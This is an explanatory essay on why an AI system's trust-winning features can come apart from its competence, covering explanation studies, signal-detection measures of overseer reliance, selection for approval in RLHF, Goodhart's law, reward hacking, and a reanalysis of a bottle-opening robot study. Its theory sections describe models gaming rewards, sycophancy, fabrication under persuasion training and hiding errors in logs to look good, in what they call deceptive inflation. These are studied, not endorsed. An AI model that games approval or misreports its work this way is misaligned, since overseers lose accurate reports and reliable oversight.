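# When the parts of an AI system that win trust are not the parts that do the work

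## What it means for trust and competence to come from different parts

Much AI software gives advice that a person may accept or overrule. Banks use it on loan applications, and hospitals use it to flag patients at risk. The overseer is whoever decides what to do with the advice, whether a person or an automated judge. Overseers can rarely check every output against the truth, so they also rely on the reasons a system gives, the look of its display or its tone. These trust-building features may be closely related to how well the system performs, or unrelated to it.

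Suppose a model reads loan applications and recommends approval or refusal, and a panel next to each recommendation lists the factors that weighed most, such as income or missed payments. Because the program computes the panel after the model has finished, removing the panel would not change any recommendation. But the loan officers may behave quite differently without it, because the panel may have been their main reason for taking the program seriously.

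*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how clinicians responded to a medical decision aid's results shown alone, with SHAP scores (a standard estimate of how far each input pushed a model's output up or down), or with a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice most readily with the clinical explanation. The explanation may have helped them see when the aid was right, or it may only have made them readier to say yes. Higher acceptance fits both possibilities, but only the second would be a dissociation, meaning a change in trust without a matching change in competence, or the reverse.

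### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, is the usual starting point. It defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. Reliance is the overseer's behaviour, meaning how often they accept or follow the system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Lee and See equate it with the automation's capability, and other writers add qualities such as integrity.

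In everyday situations, trust and reliance can occur separately. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, but the match can be luck. Suppose the loan program is right 80% of the time, and an officer who likes the panel happens to trust it about that much. If the model gets worse but the panel stays the same, the officer's trust will stay the same too. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) therefore counts trust as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness caused it.

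### Three arrangements and the removal test

Saying that trust and competence "come from different parts" can mean more than one thing. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) surveys the features of autonomous systems that affect users' trust and places them on a continuum. It runs from "integral" features, whose loss badly damages the system's main function, to "supplemental" ones, whose loss has no effect on it. Three arrangements follow from this continuum.

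Sometimes the same part earns the trust and does the work. One of the survey's examples is a vehicle that estimates its risk of collision and slows down when the risk is high. The slowing prevents crashes, and passengers notice it.

In other systems, several parts do the work but one gets most of the credit. Israelsen and Ahmed describe an unmanned vehicle that leads a convoy through a road network while evading a pursuer. One component estimates the pursuer's location from unreliable sensor readings, and another chooses the turns. If the human supervisor sees only the turns, drawn on a map, the supervisor will trust the route planner. It deserves some of that trust, but the escape depends just as much on the sensor component. A robot that researchers trained to open medicine bottles is another example.

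And sometimes the trusted part does no work at all, like the loan panel.

Finding that the most trusted part contributes less than another part does not show that it contributes nothing, so the convoy should not be treated like the loan panel. The convoy supervisor has an incomplete picture, but the planner really is steering. An incomplete picture can still be dangerous. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how closely a person's trust tracks particular sub-functions of a machine. When it is low, people extend the trust that one part earned to the whole machine, including parts that have stopped working.

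A removal test distinguishes the arrangements. The experimenter removes or alters one part, reruns the same tasks and measures success. A working component is a part whose removal makes the system do its task worse. Separately, the experimenter shows people the system with and without the part and measures their trust. Removing the collision estimate should lower both success and trust. Removing the convoy's sensor component lowers success but may hardly change trust, at least until the vehicle gets caught. Removing the loan panel lowers only trust.

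The test can mislead when two components back each other up, because removing either one may change nothing even though removing both causes serious failure. Removal can also change several things at once. For example, a screen without its panel has less text and looks emptier. Altering one property at a time is safer, as *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) illustrates. Members of the public and medical students reported more trust in explanations from a method named Occlusion-1 than in SHAP explanations, apparently because of their content. Once the researchers controlled for format, most of that advantage disappeared, and they concluded that people mainly preferred text. The 2025 clinical study, in which participants preferred a clinical explanation to SHAP scores, is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it.

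The loan panel doesn't improve the model's accuracy, but it might help an officer notice that the model ignored a second income. The officer and the model together would then do better with the panel than without it. Showing that a feature is useless therefore requires measuring the overseer's decisions as well as the system's.

Language models are a harder case because their explanations and answers are both text. Many models write a reasoning trace before the final answer. A model produces each new word from the text so far, so the trace can help produce the answer, and editing it may then change the answer. The trace can also have no effect, if the model would have given the same answer without it. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, possibly by a different process from the one that produced the answer.

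Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. It is separate from whether the explanation helped produce that answer. The loan panel could report the model's weightings with perfect accuracy and still contribute nothing to the recommendation. A reasoning trace could help a model reach an answer but describe the process inaccurately. Overseers may not even see the trace itself. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied accounts in which an AI system claims to have checked its sources and verified its recommendation, and they note that such an account need not faithfully record anything the system did.

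### Why a higher trust rating proves little

Trust ratings often rise because the system got better, but they are only loosely related to how people use the system. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their use of the system did not follow their ratings.

An explanation can change how closely people watch a robot without changing how well the robot works. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had 60 people play the video game Snake while supervising a small robot as it crossed a map. Half of them heard beforehand which squares the robot's program was supposed to avoid. The robot followed a preset path, so the explanation could not have improved its driving. In the first two of three runs, people who had heard the explanation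 kept more of their attention on the game around the time of the robot's errors. By the third run, the difference had disappeared. Questionnaires after each run showed neither this difference nor lower trust when the robot made errors.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately, meaning they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

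Counting how often people follow the system is a better measure, but an overseer who accepts everything without judgement would get a perfect score. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a similar objection to measuring accuracy, because two interfaces can lead to equally accurate decisions even when one of them has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

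Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out signals from noise, separates the two things that a count of acceptances mixes together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argued in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* for applying it to people who look for errors in AI outputs, and several 2026 papers use it.

Let H be the share of right outputs that the overseer accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, also known as the false acceptance rate. The function z converts a share into a score on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then

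$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

Each output can be modelled as giving the overseer some impression of soundness. The impressions from right outputs form one bell curve, and those from wrong outputs form another that is equally wide but centred lower. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that discrimination (d') is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and that the acceptance threshold (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Discrimination measures how well the overseer tells right from wrong. The threshold measures how much soundness the overseer demands, so an overseer with a lower threshold accepts outputs more readily.

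Now suppose a reviewer judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers, first without an explanation and then with one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 64% |
| All answers accepted | 50% | 72% |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 58% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | 0 | −0.60 |

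Without the explanation the z-scores are 0.25 and −0.25, which gives a d' of 0.51 and a c of 0. With it they are 0.84 and 0.36, so d' is 0.48 and c is −0.60. A product team that looked only at acceptance would see a jump from 50% to 72% and might well call the explanation a success. The reviewer is no better at spotting errors and lets through 24 more of them. (The small drop in d' means nothing by itself. With 100 answers of each kind, the sampling error of each d' is nearly 0.2.)

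A lower threshold for accepting advice is not always bad. If the reviewer and the explanation stay the same but the system is right 90% of the time instead of 50%, the share of correct decisions rises from 60% to about 76%, even though the reviewer is no better at telling right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches the same result in general form, finding that readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that an explanation helped anyone tell right from wrong.

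Nor do displays of diligence always make an overseer more lenient. Chen and colleagues had five language models audit recommendations that came with increasingly elaborate accounts of how the recommending system had checked its work. The evidence exposing each error was always in view, and the auditors caught nearly all the errors at every level of detail. What changed was their treatment of correct recommendations. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of them with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one, while the two frontier models barely moved. (Chen and colleagues count a rejected error as a hit, so their c has the opposite sign to the one above; d' comes out the same.)

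### Measuring appropriate reliance

An overseer who agrees with correct advice may have recognised its quality, or may simply have held the same opinion already. Schemmer and colleagues get around this by asking for a decision before the advice and another one after it, and then counting only the cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed. They compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
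- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person stuck to the right answer.

A perfect judge of advice scores 100% on both. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores 0% and 100%.

In their 2023 experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. The researchers picked the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time. For one group, the program also highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR did not clearly differ, at 71.9% without the highlighting and 69.5% with it. Average trust was 4.45 without it and 4.40 with it on a seven-point scale.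 A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect.

Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. Without highlighting, participants kept their own answer in about 70% of disagreements when the AI was right and about 72% when it was wrong, which looks much more like stubbornness than discernment. If we put the group averages into the formulas above, counting a switch to the AI's answer as acceptance, d' is roughly 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it, while c falls from about 0.56 to 0.40. This calculation is crude because the two ratios come from different sets of cases, but it suggests that highlighting made people a little better at judging the advice and a little readier to take it.

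That result counts against the blanket claim that explanations only win people over. But it is one borderline result with a simple classifier, and the later review by Raees and Papangelis lists explanations of this type, which show the influence of individual features, among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance.

### How approval enters training

Overseers' judgements also shape the systems themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, which replaces human raters because it can score far more answers than people could read. If people preferred an answer because of a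 feature that has no bearing on its correctness, training may strengthen that feature without making the answers more correct.

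## Theory: when selecting for approval favours persuasiveness over competence

A small model shows how training on approval could make a system more persuasive without making it much better at its task. Suppose an overseer gives each answer a score

$$S = Q + wP.$$

Q is competence, or how good the answer really is. P is persuasiveness, or everything else about it that wins approval, such as a confident tone or a tidy explanation. The weight w is how much a point of persuasiveness counts compared with a point of competence. An overseer who could check every answer against the truth would have a w of zero.

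### Keeping the best of 16 answers

Say a language model writes 16 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N selection. It is also a convenient stand-in for RLHF, which likewise makes high-scoring answers more common. Assume that Q and P are independent, that each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero, and that w = 1. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With standard deviations σ_Q and σ_P, the average gains are

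$$\Delta Q = \frac{1.77\,\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + w^2\sigma_P^2}}, \qquad \Delta P = \frac{1.77\,w\,\sigma_P^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + w^2\sigma_P^2}}.$$

If both standard deviations are 1, each trait gains about 1.25, so the overseer gets an answer that is both more persuasive and much better. But suppose the 16 answers are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation in competence of only 0.3. Competence then gains about 0.15 and persuasiveness about 1.69. This happens because the answers differ less in competence, so there is less to select from. The overseer is no more gullible than before, since w is still 1.

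| Case (persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 1 throughout) | Gain in competence | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence varies by 1, best of 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Competence varies by 0.3, best of 16 | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| Same, best of 1,000 | 0.28 | 3.10 |
| Same, best of 16, overseer ignores persuasiveness (w = 0) | 0.53 | 0 |
| Same, best of 16, correlation between Q and P of +0.5 | 0.36 | 1.72 |
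| Same, best of 16, correlation between Q and P of −0.5 | −0.12 | 1.69 |

So selection mostly changes whichever rewarded trait varies most. This does no harm if competence varies little because all 16 answers are right, since the overseer gets a well-presented right answer, but if all 16 are wrong, the overseer gets the most convincing wrong one.

The bell curves are a convenience. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general rule about idealised RLHF: light training changes the average of any trait by

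$$\beta \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait}, \text{reward}),$$

where β is the strength of the training and the covariance is the one among the model's answers before training. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that had the trait beforehand. Other things equal, a habit that appears in half of a model's answers therefore gives training about 25 times as much to work on as a habit that appears in 1% of them.

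Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what the user already believes. They gave public reward models prompts in which a user voiced a mistaken belief, and on roughly 30–40% of the prompts the models scored agreement above correction on average. As the rule predicts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. Human ratings do not uniformly favour agreement either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the pull towards agreement depends on the subject, how the ratings were collected and whether the user's claim is valid.

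### When persuasiveness is cheaper to change

Economists had worked out a related result for wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend more time on the basic skills the tests cover, and less on curiosity or creative thinking. Their other main example is a builder renovating a home. The owner can easily see whether the work finished on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, the owner does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, because in the model any such bonus would draw all of the builder's attention to the deadline.

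The result assumes that an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other, and that the builder will do a certain amount of careful work without a bonus. Language models have no working day to divide up. The nearest equivalent in RLHF is a penalty, which developers usually include, for moving the model far from its original behaviour. If Q and P are independent bell curves, raising a trait's average by δ incurs a penalty proportional to δ²/σ². When competence has a standard deviation of 0.3, moving it by a given amount therefore costs about 11 times as much as moving persuasiveness. The gains come out in the same ratio as in the best-of-16 case. In this simple setting, "varies most" and "cheapest to change" are the same property. (They can come apart in real training, which can also teach a model to do things that it never did before.)

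Whether an overseer can learn anything from a trust-building feature also depends on how hard the feature is to produce. In Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A quantity y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who bought 1.5 units would end up with 0.5, so they do better to buy none and earn 1. A more productive worker who buys 1.5 units ends up with 1.25, so they buy it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart perfectly, and the same holds for any requirement between 1 and 2.

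Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, so a feature can be informative without being a working component. Education is informative here because it costs less able workers more. If 1.5 units cost everyone 0.75, everyone would buy them, and employers couldn't use education to tell workers apart. Spence's employer would eventually notice this, because employers find out how good workers are after hiring them.

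Careful prose and a list of references used to be decent evidence of competence, since a person who didn't know the subject would struggle to produce them. This probably no longer holds for language models, which can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. Citations are still useful evidence if an overseer checks them, because sources that support a wrong answer are harder to find.

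### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. People now apply the term "Goodhart's law" to almost any failure that comes from pursuing a measure instead of the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures.

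In the mildest form, called regressional, selecting for a high score on any imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. In the example where competence varied little, the winning answer scores 1.84 above average but is only 0.15 better than average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people learned to trust the measure. For example, an overseer may have found that longer explanations came with better answers when all the explanations ran to a few paragraphs. The overseer can't infer from this that a forty-page explanation will come with a better answer.

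In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that manipulates the measure to serve its own goals. The 2022 paper left this mechanism out because its models were too weak to do this, and warned that its results might not carry over to stronger ones. Later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing beliefs and found substantially more misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, though some of the fabrication may have been ordinary error.

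These results leave open whether competence stalls or falls. For independent bell curves it never falls, however hard the developer selects, but this depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the goal plus an independent error. With bell-curve errors, the measure and the goal stay correlated even among the very top scores, and the correlation fades extremely slowly. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the correlation at the top can become negative, and further selection then makes things worse. For such thick-tailed errors, the paper suggests a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be, under which keeping the best 1 in 16 would require a correlation of about 0.998 between measure and goal. Human approval is surely nowhere near that.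 Whether its errors have thick tails is an empirical question.

### What the theory of reward hacking proves

In machine learning, reward hacking means doing well on a stand-in reward while doing badly on the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders.

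Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one, although it ties some plans. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms.

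The main theorem covers robots that may also act at random. If every random policy is available, a stand-in reward that never misorders two policies must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. The proof is easiest to follow when the robot may pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. If the stand-in places some plan relatively higher between the best and worst plans than the true reward does, then some random mix of the best and worst falls between those two placements, so the stand-in ranks the plan above the mix while the true reward ranks it below.

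For a finite set of policies, by contrast, some imperfect but unhackable reward always exists, although knowing this isn't enough to find one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a technical condition in this second theorem.

The score S = Q + wP is hackable, because an answer that is 0.1 worse and one point more persuasive beats its rival. The theorem also shows that patching a few known flaws in a score won't make it safe in Skalse and colleagues' sense. It doesn't show how often training will find a misordered pair, or how much competence would be lost as a result. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it treats a stand-in that overlooks a good policy as seriously as one that rewards a bad policy.

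Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as follows: hacking occurs only if the policy that maximises a reasonable stand-in for the true reward does worse on the true reward than the policy the developers started from. The best-of-16 example doesn't qualify, because competence rose by 0.15. Under this definition, a system could become far more persuasive and barely more competent without reward hacking.

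*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a more realistic overseer, who sees only part of the work. It compares the policy that looks best to this overseer with the policy that is best. If the two differ, and the same work always produces the same visible record, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation is making the overseer overestimate the work by more than the best policy would. Overjustification is giving up real performance so that the overseer underestimates the work less. The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

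In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the overseer reads only the log. If the overseer takes a log without error messages as a good sign, training favours hiding the errors. An overseer who is suspicious enough removes that incentive, but too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, an overseer who doubts every quiet log ends up rewarding long, cluttered ones that nobody wanted.

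### Why competence might keep up

The argument so far treats the overseer as rather passive. An overseer who knows that developers have trained a system to sound confident can give less credit for confidence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat because ordinary probability theory gives the amount by which to mark a score down. When competence varies by 0.3, each point of score predicts only 0.083 points of competence. An overseer who knows this will correctly expect the winner, with a score of 1.84, to have a competence of about 0.15.

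That overseer judges the chosen answer accurately but still gets a mediocre one, because marking every score down by the same factor doesn't change which answer scores highest. To get a better answer, the overseer has to observe persuasiveness separately and subtract it, which would bring the gain in competence up to 0.53. This is feasible for something like length, which a program can count, but much harder for a quality that the overseer experiences only as the impression that an answer is sound.

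*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses how to persuade a rational audience. In one example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out, but must report the result honestly. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Sixty per cent of defendants then look guilty, and half of those are guilty. The judge convicts everyone who looks guilty, although she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

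The judge's average belief hasn't changed. She thinks guilt is 50% likely in six cases out of ten and impossible in the other four, which averages to the 30% she started with. This limits persuasion, and it counts against any theory in which training steadily raises a well-informed overseer's trust. But the investigation does change her decisions. She would have acquitted everyone without it, and now she convicts 60% of defendants. This rise in acceptance doesn't make her more accurate, since she is right 70% of the time either way, even though nobody lied or was irrational.

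The judge in this theory also has protections that users of AI systems often lack. She knows exactly how the prosecutor investigates, and he can't distort or conceal what he finds. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor publicly chooses how much to learn and can then withhold some of it, as long as the judge can verify whatever he reveals. A trained model resembles the prosecutor in one respect, because training fixes its behaviour before any particular question comes up. But users can't inspect that behaviour, and nothing obliges the model to report honestly. Lang and colleagues likewise find that the gap between looking good and being good disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows the system's policy, but they call that case unrealistic. Language models can already play the prosecutor's part. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and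 You (2025) found that the strategies of leading models fit this theory, and that reinforcement learning made even small models considerably more persuasive.

Another objection is that truth may be easier to defend. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that revealing the facts tends to help the prosecutor when the defendant is guilty and hurt him when the defendant is innocent. If overseers question the answers they are given, right answers will generally hold up better than wrong ones, and competence and persuasiveness will be correlated. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, depends on this asymmetry. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 more than doubles the gain in competence, from 0.15 to 0.36, but persuasiveness still gains nearly five times as much as competence.

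Perhaps the best argument for optimism is that some explanations can't be good unless their author is competent. A mathematical proof, for example, can't pass a computer's line-by-line check unless it is valid. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach advanced thinking, then paying for test scores improves both, and the employer should pay more for them. If overseers check explanations closely, a developer who rewards better explanations would likewise make the system better at its task. The result therefore depends heavily on which features the overseer rewards. Rewarding step-by-step reasoning that the overseer can follow and test might also improve competence, but it is hard to see how rewarding a warm tone would.

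### When persuasiveness should rise alone

Taken together, the models predict that selection for approval will raise persuasiveness with little or no gain in competence when four conditions hold.

1. Overseers give higher scores to answers with the feature even when correctness is the same. Experimenters can test this by adding the feature to right and wrong answers alike.
2. The feature varies more than correctness does among the answers that the system produces, or training can change it more cheaply.
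3. The feature comes about as easily with wrong answers as with right ones. In the example, a correlation below −0.3 between persuasiveness and competence would make competence fall.
4. Overseers don't correct for the feature, because they don't know that training has favoured it, can't separate it from quality, or never find out which answers were wrong.

If all four hold, approval and the false acceptance rate should both rise after training, while accuracy on an independent test stays roughly flat. If the feature makes right and wrong answers look sounder by the same amount, the acceptance threshold will fall and discrimination (d') will stay the same. A rise in d' would count against the prediction, because it would mean the new features help overseers tell right answers from wrong ones.

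Selection for approval should improve accuracy most on questions that a system gets right about half the time, because that is where the correctness of its answers varies most. Correctness hardly varies on questions that the system nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. On those it nearly always gets wrong, selection should mainly make the errors more convincing.

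## Robot and automation experiments

Robots make it fairly easy to test whether trust and competence come from different parts. Engineers often build a robot's software in separate modules, so they can switch one off and count how often the robot still succeeds. They can also show everyone the same film of the robot with different explanations displayed beside it, so that only the explanation varies. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, did both with a robot that opens medicine bottles. They concluded that the parts of a robot that best earn trust need not be the parts that contribute most to its performance.

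### How the robot works

Child-resistant caps are hard for a robot to learn to open from video because the push or squeeze that unlocks them hardly shows on camera. Edmonds and colleagues instead used recordings of people opening bottles while wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. The 64 recordings covered three bottles: one without a lock, one that needs a push and a twist, and one that opens only when the lid is pinched at the right points. A two-armed robot used two modules to learn from these recordings.

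The symbolic planner deals in named actions such as grasp, push, twist and pull. From the labelled recordings, a program worked out an action grammar, which sets out the orders in which these actions can occur and gives each branch a probability, much as a grammar of English allows some word orders and rules out others. To choose the next action a, the planner takes the actions so far and computes

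$$p(a \mid \text{past}) = \frac{p(\text{past, then } a)}{p(\text{past})},$$

where both probabilities on the right come from the grammar. It then picks an action at random in proportion to these probabilities. The planner makes no use of the force sensors, so it may go on to twist a cap when the push has failed to release the lock.

The haptic model is a neural network that predicts the next action from the gripper's position and the forces on it. A gripper and a human hand produce very different readings when they do the same thing, so the network first converts the robot's readings into a compressed description of what a person's hand would register at that point. From this it predicts what the person would have done next. It uses only the current action and forces, so it can fail to identify which step it has reached in a long sequence.

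A parser, which is a program that checks sequences against a grammar, combines the two modules. Roughly speaking, it multiplies their probabilities,

$$\text{score}(a) = p_{\text{grammar}}(a \mid \text{past}) \times p_{\text{haptic}}(a \mid \text{forces}),$$

and the robot performs the action with the highest score. An action that the grammar rules out scores zero, whatever the sensors register. Edmonds and colleagues illustrate the method with a small grammar in which a push is likelier than a pinch, by 60% to 40%. Once the parser takes a set of sensor readings into account, the pinch comes out about twice as likely as the push.

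### What each module contributed

Edmonds and colleagues then ran a removal test, in which the robot tried to open five bottles using the planner alone, the haptic model alone and the two combined. It made 31 attempts on each bottle in each condition. Two of the bottles were new to the robot, with familiar kinds of lock that produced quite different sensor readings.

The planner and haptic model combined did best on every bottle. Across all five bottles, the combination beat the planner alone (P = 0.0015) and the haptic model alone (P < 0.001), so each module contributed to success. The two modules did not differ significantly (P = 0.72). With 155 attempts per version, the published test statistics imply that the modules' overall success rates were within about three percentage points of each other, and that the combination's lead over either was at most about 21 points.

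The planner did slightly better on the bottle without a lock, and the haptic model did better on the pinch lock, the hardest of the five, where touch supplies information that the planner lacks. But on new bottles, the planner did about as well as on familiar ones of the same kind, while the haptic model did much worse. These comparisons are all uncertain, because with 31 attempts each, two versions must differ by about 25 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, and the paper reports tests only for the five bottles together.

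### What people trusted

To measure trust, Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 psychology students and assigned each at random to one of five groups. They dropped 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the haptic display, which left 150. Everyone watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to open the same bottle.

The groups differed in what came with the videos. The symbolic panel showed the planner's choices step by step as the robot moved. The haptic panel was a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force on it rose. One group saw both panels, one saw neither, and one read a short summary at the end of each video explaining why the robot had succeeded or failed. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new video without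 panels and predicted, at each step, which of eight actions would come next.

| What came with the videos | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Haptic panel | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Symbolic panel | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both panels | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Trust was about 10 points higher with the symbolic panel than with the videos alone (P = 0.027), and about 11 points higher with both panels (P = 0.019). The haptic panel alone made no significant difference. Comparing these results with the bottle results, Edmonds and colleagues argue that the haptic model matters a great deal for the hardest lock, but that the planner's symbolic panel produced most of the trust. They find this unsurprising because the component that best explains the robot's behavior need not contribute most to its performance.

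### How well the evidence supports the conclusion

The conclusion depends on a comparison between the symbolic panel and the haptic panel, but trust ratings in those two groups did not differ significantly. The gap was 6.2 points, with a P value of about 0.16 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2.5 to 15, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Only the symbolic panel scored significantly higher than the bare videos, but that does not make the difference between the two panels significant.

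The evidence that the symbolic panel raised trust at all is stronger. The four groups that read no summary cover every combination of the two panels, so each panel's effect can be averaged over people who did and didn't see the other one. On this calculation, the symbolic panel added 8.6 points (P about 0.007) and the haptic panel 2.4 (P about 0.45). This helps because the paper's own tests, which compare pairs of groups, are weaker than they look. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and a standard correction for ten comparisons would require a P value below 0.005. None of the pairwise trust results meets that threshold, but two of the prediction results do. People who saw the symbolic panel, alone or with the haptic one, were better at predicting what the robot would do than people who saw only the videos.

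The argument about performance has a similar gap. A clear dissociation would require the module whose display earned more trust to contribute less to performance. But removing the planner reduced the robot's performance about as much as removing the haptic model. The results for the pinch lock support the paper's interpretation, while those for the new bottles, on which the planner held up better, count against it.

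The two modules did comparable amounts of work, but the display of one probably earned more trust than the display of the other. This case is closer to Israelsen and Ahmed's convoy than to the loan panel, because the symbolic panel displayed the calculations of a module that the robot needed. The study therefore doesn't show that people trust useless parts.

The study has better support for a less surprising dissociation between trust and competence. Every group watched the same two attempts, so the symbolic panel raised trust without any change in the robot's competence. The study doesn't establish whether those viewers trusted the robot too much. One success and one failure are little evidence of a robot's reliability, and a display of a sensible plan is some evidence that the robot can do the task. People also learned enough from the panel to predict the robot's actions in a new video.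 Nobody had to decide whether to let the robot continue, so the study can't show whether the panel would have helped anyone distinguish a good attempt from a failing one.

People who read the text summary predicted the robot's actions better than people who saw only the videos (P = 0.036), but they did not trust it more. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second, quantitative measure of trust. That seems wrong, because someone can accurately predict that a robot will fail. If accuracy measures understanding instead, the summary improved people's understanding of the robot but not their trust in it, possibly because it explained the failure as well as the success.

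The summary also differed from the panels in that the researchers wrote it themselves, it came after the video instead of during it, and it was less detailed. The panels differed from each other in format too, since one named actions in words and the other was a coloured picture. The presentation may therefore matter more than the modules behind the panels. In the 2024 study of SHAP and Occlusion-1, people seemed to favour explanations in text, but here they rated the text summary lowest, so people probably don't trust any one format in every case.

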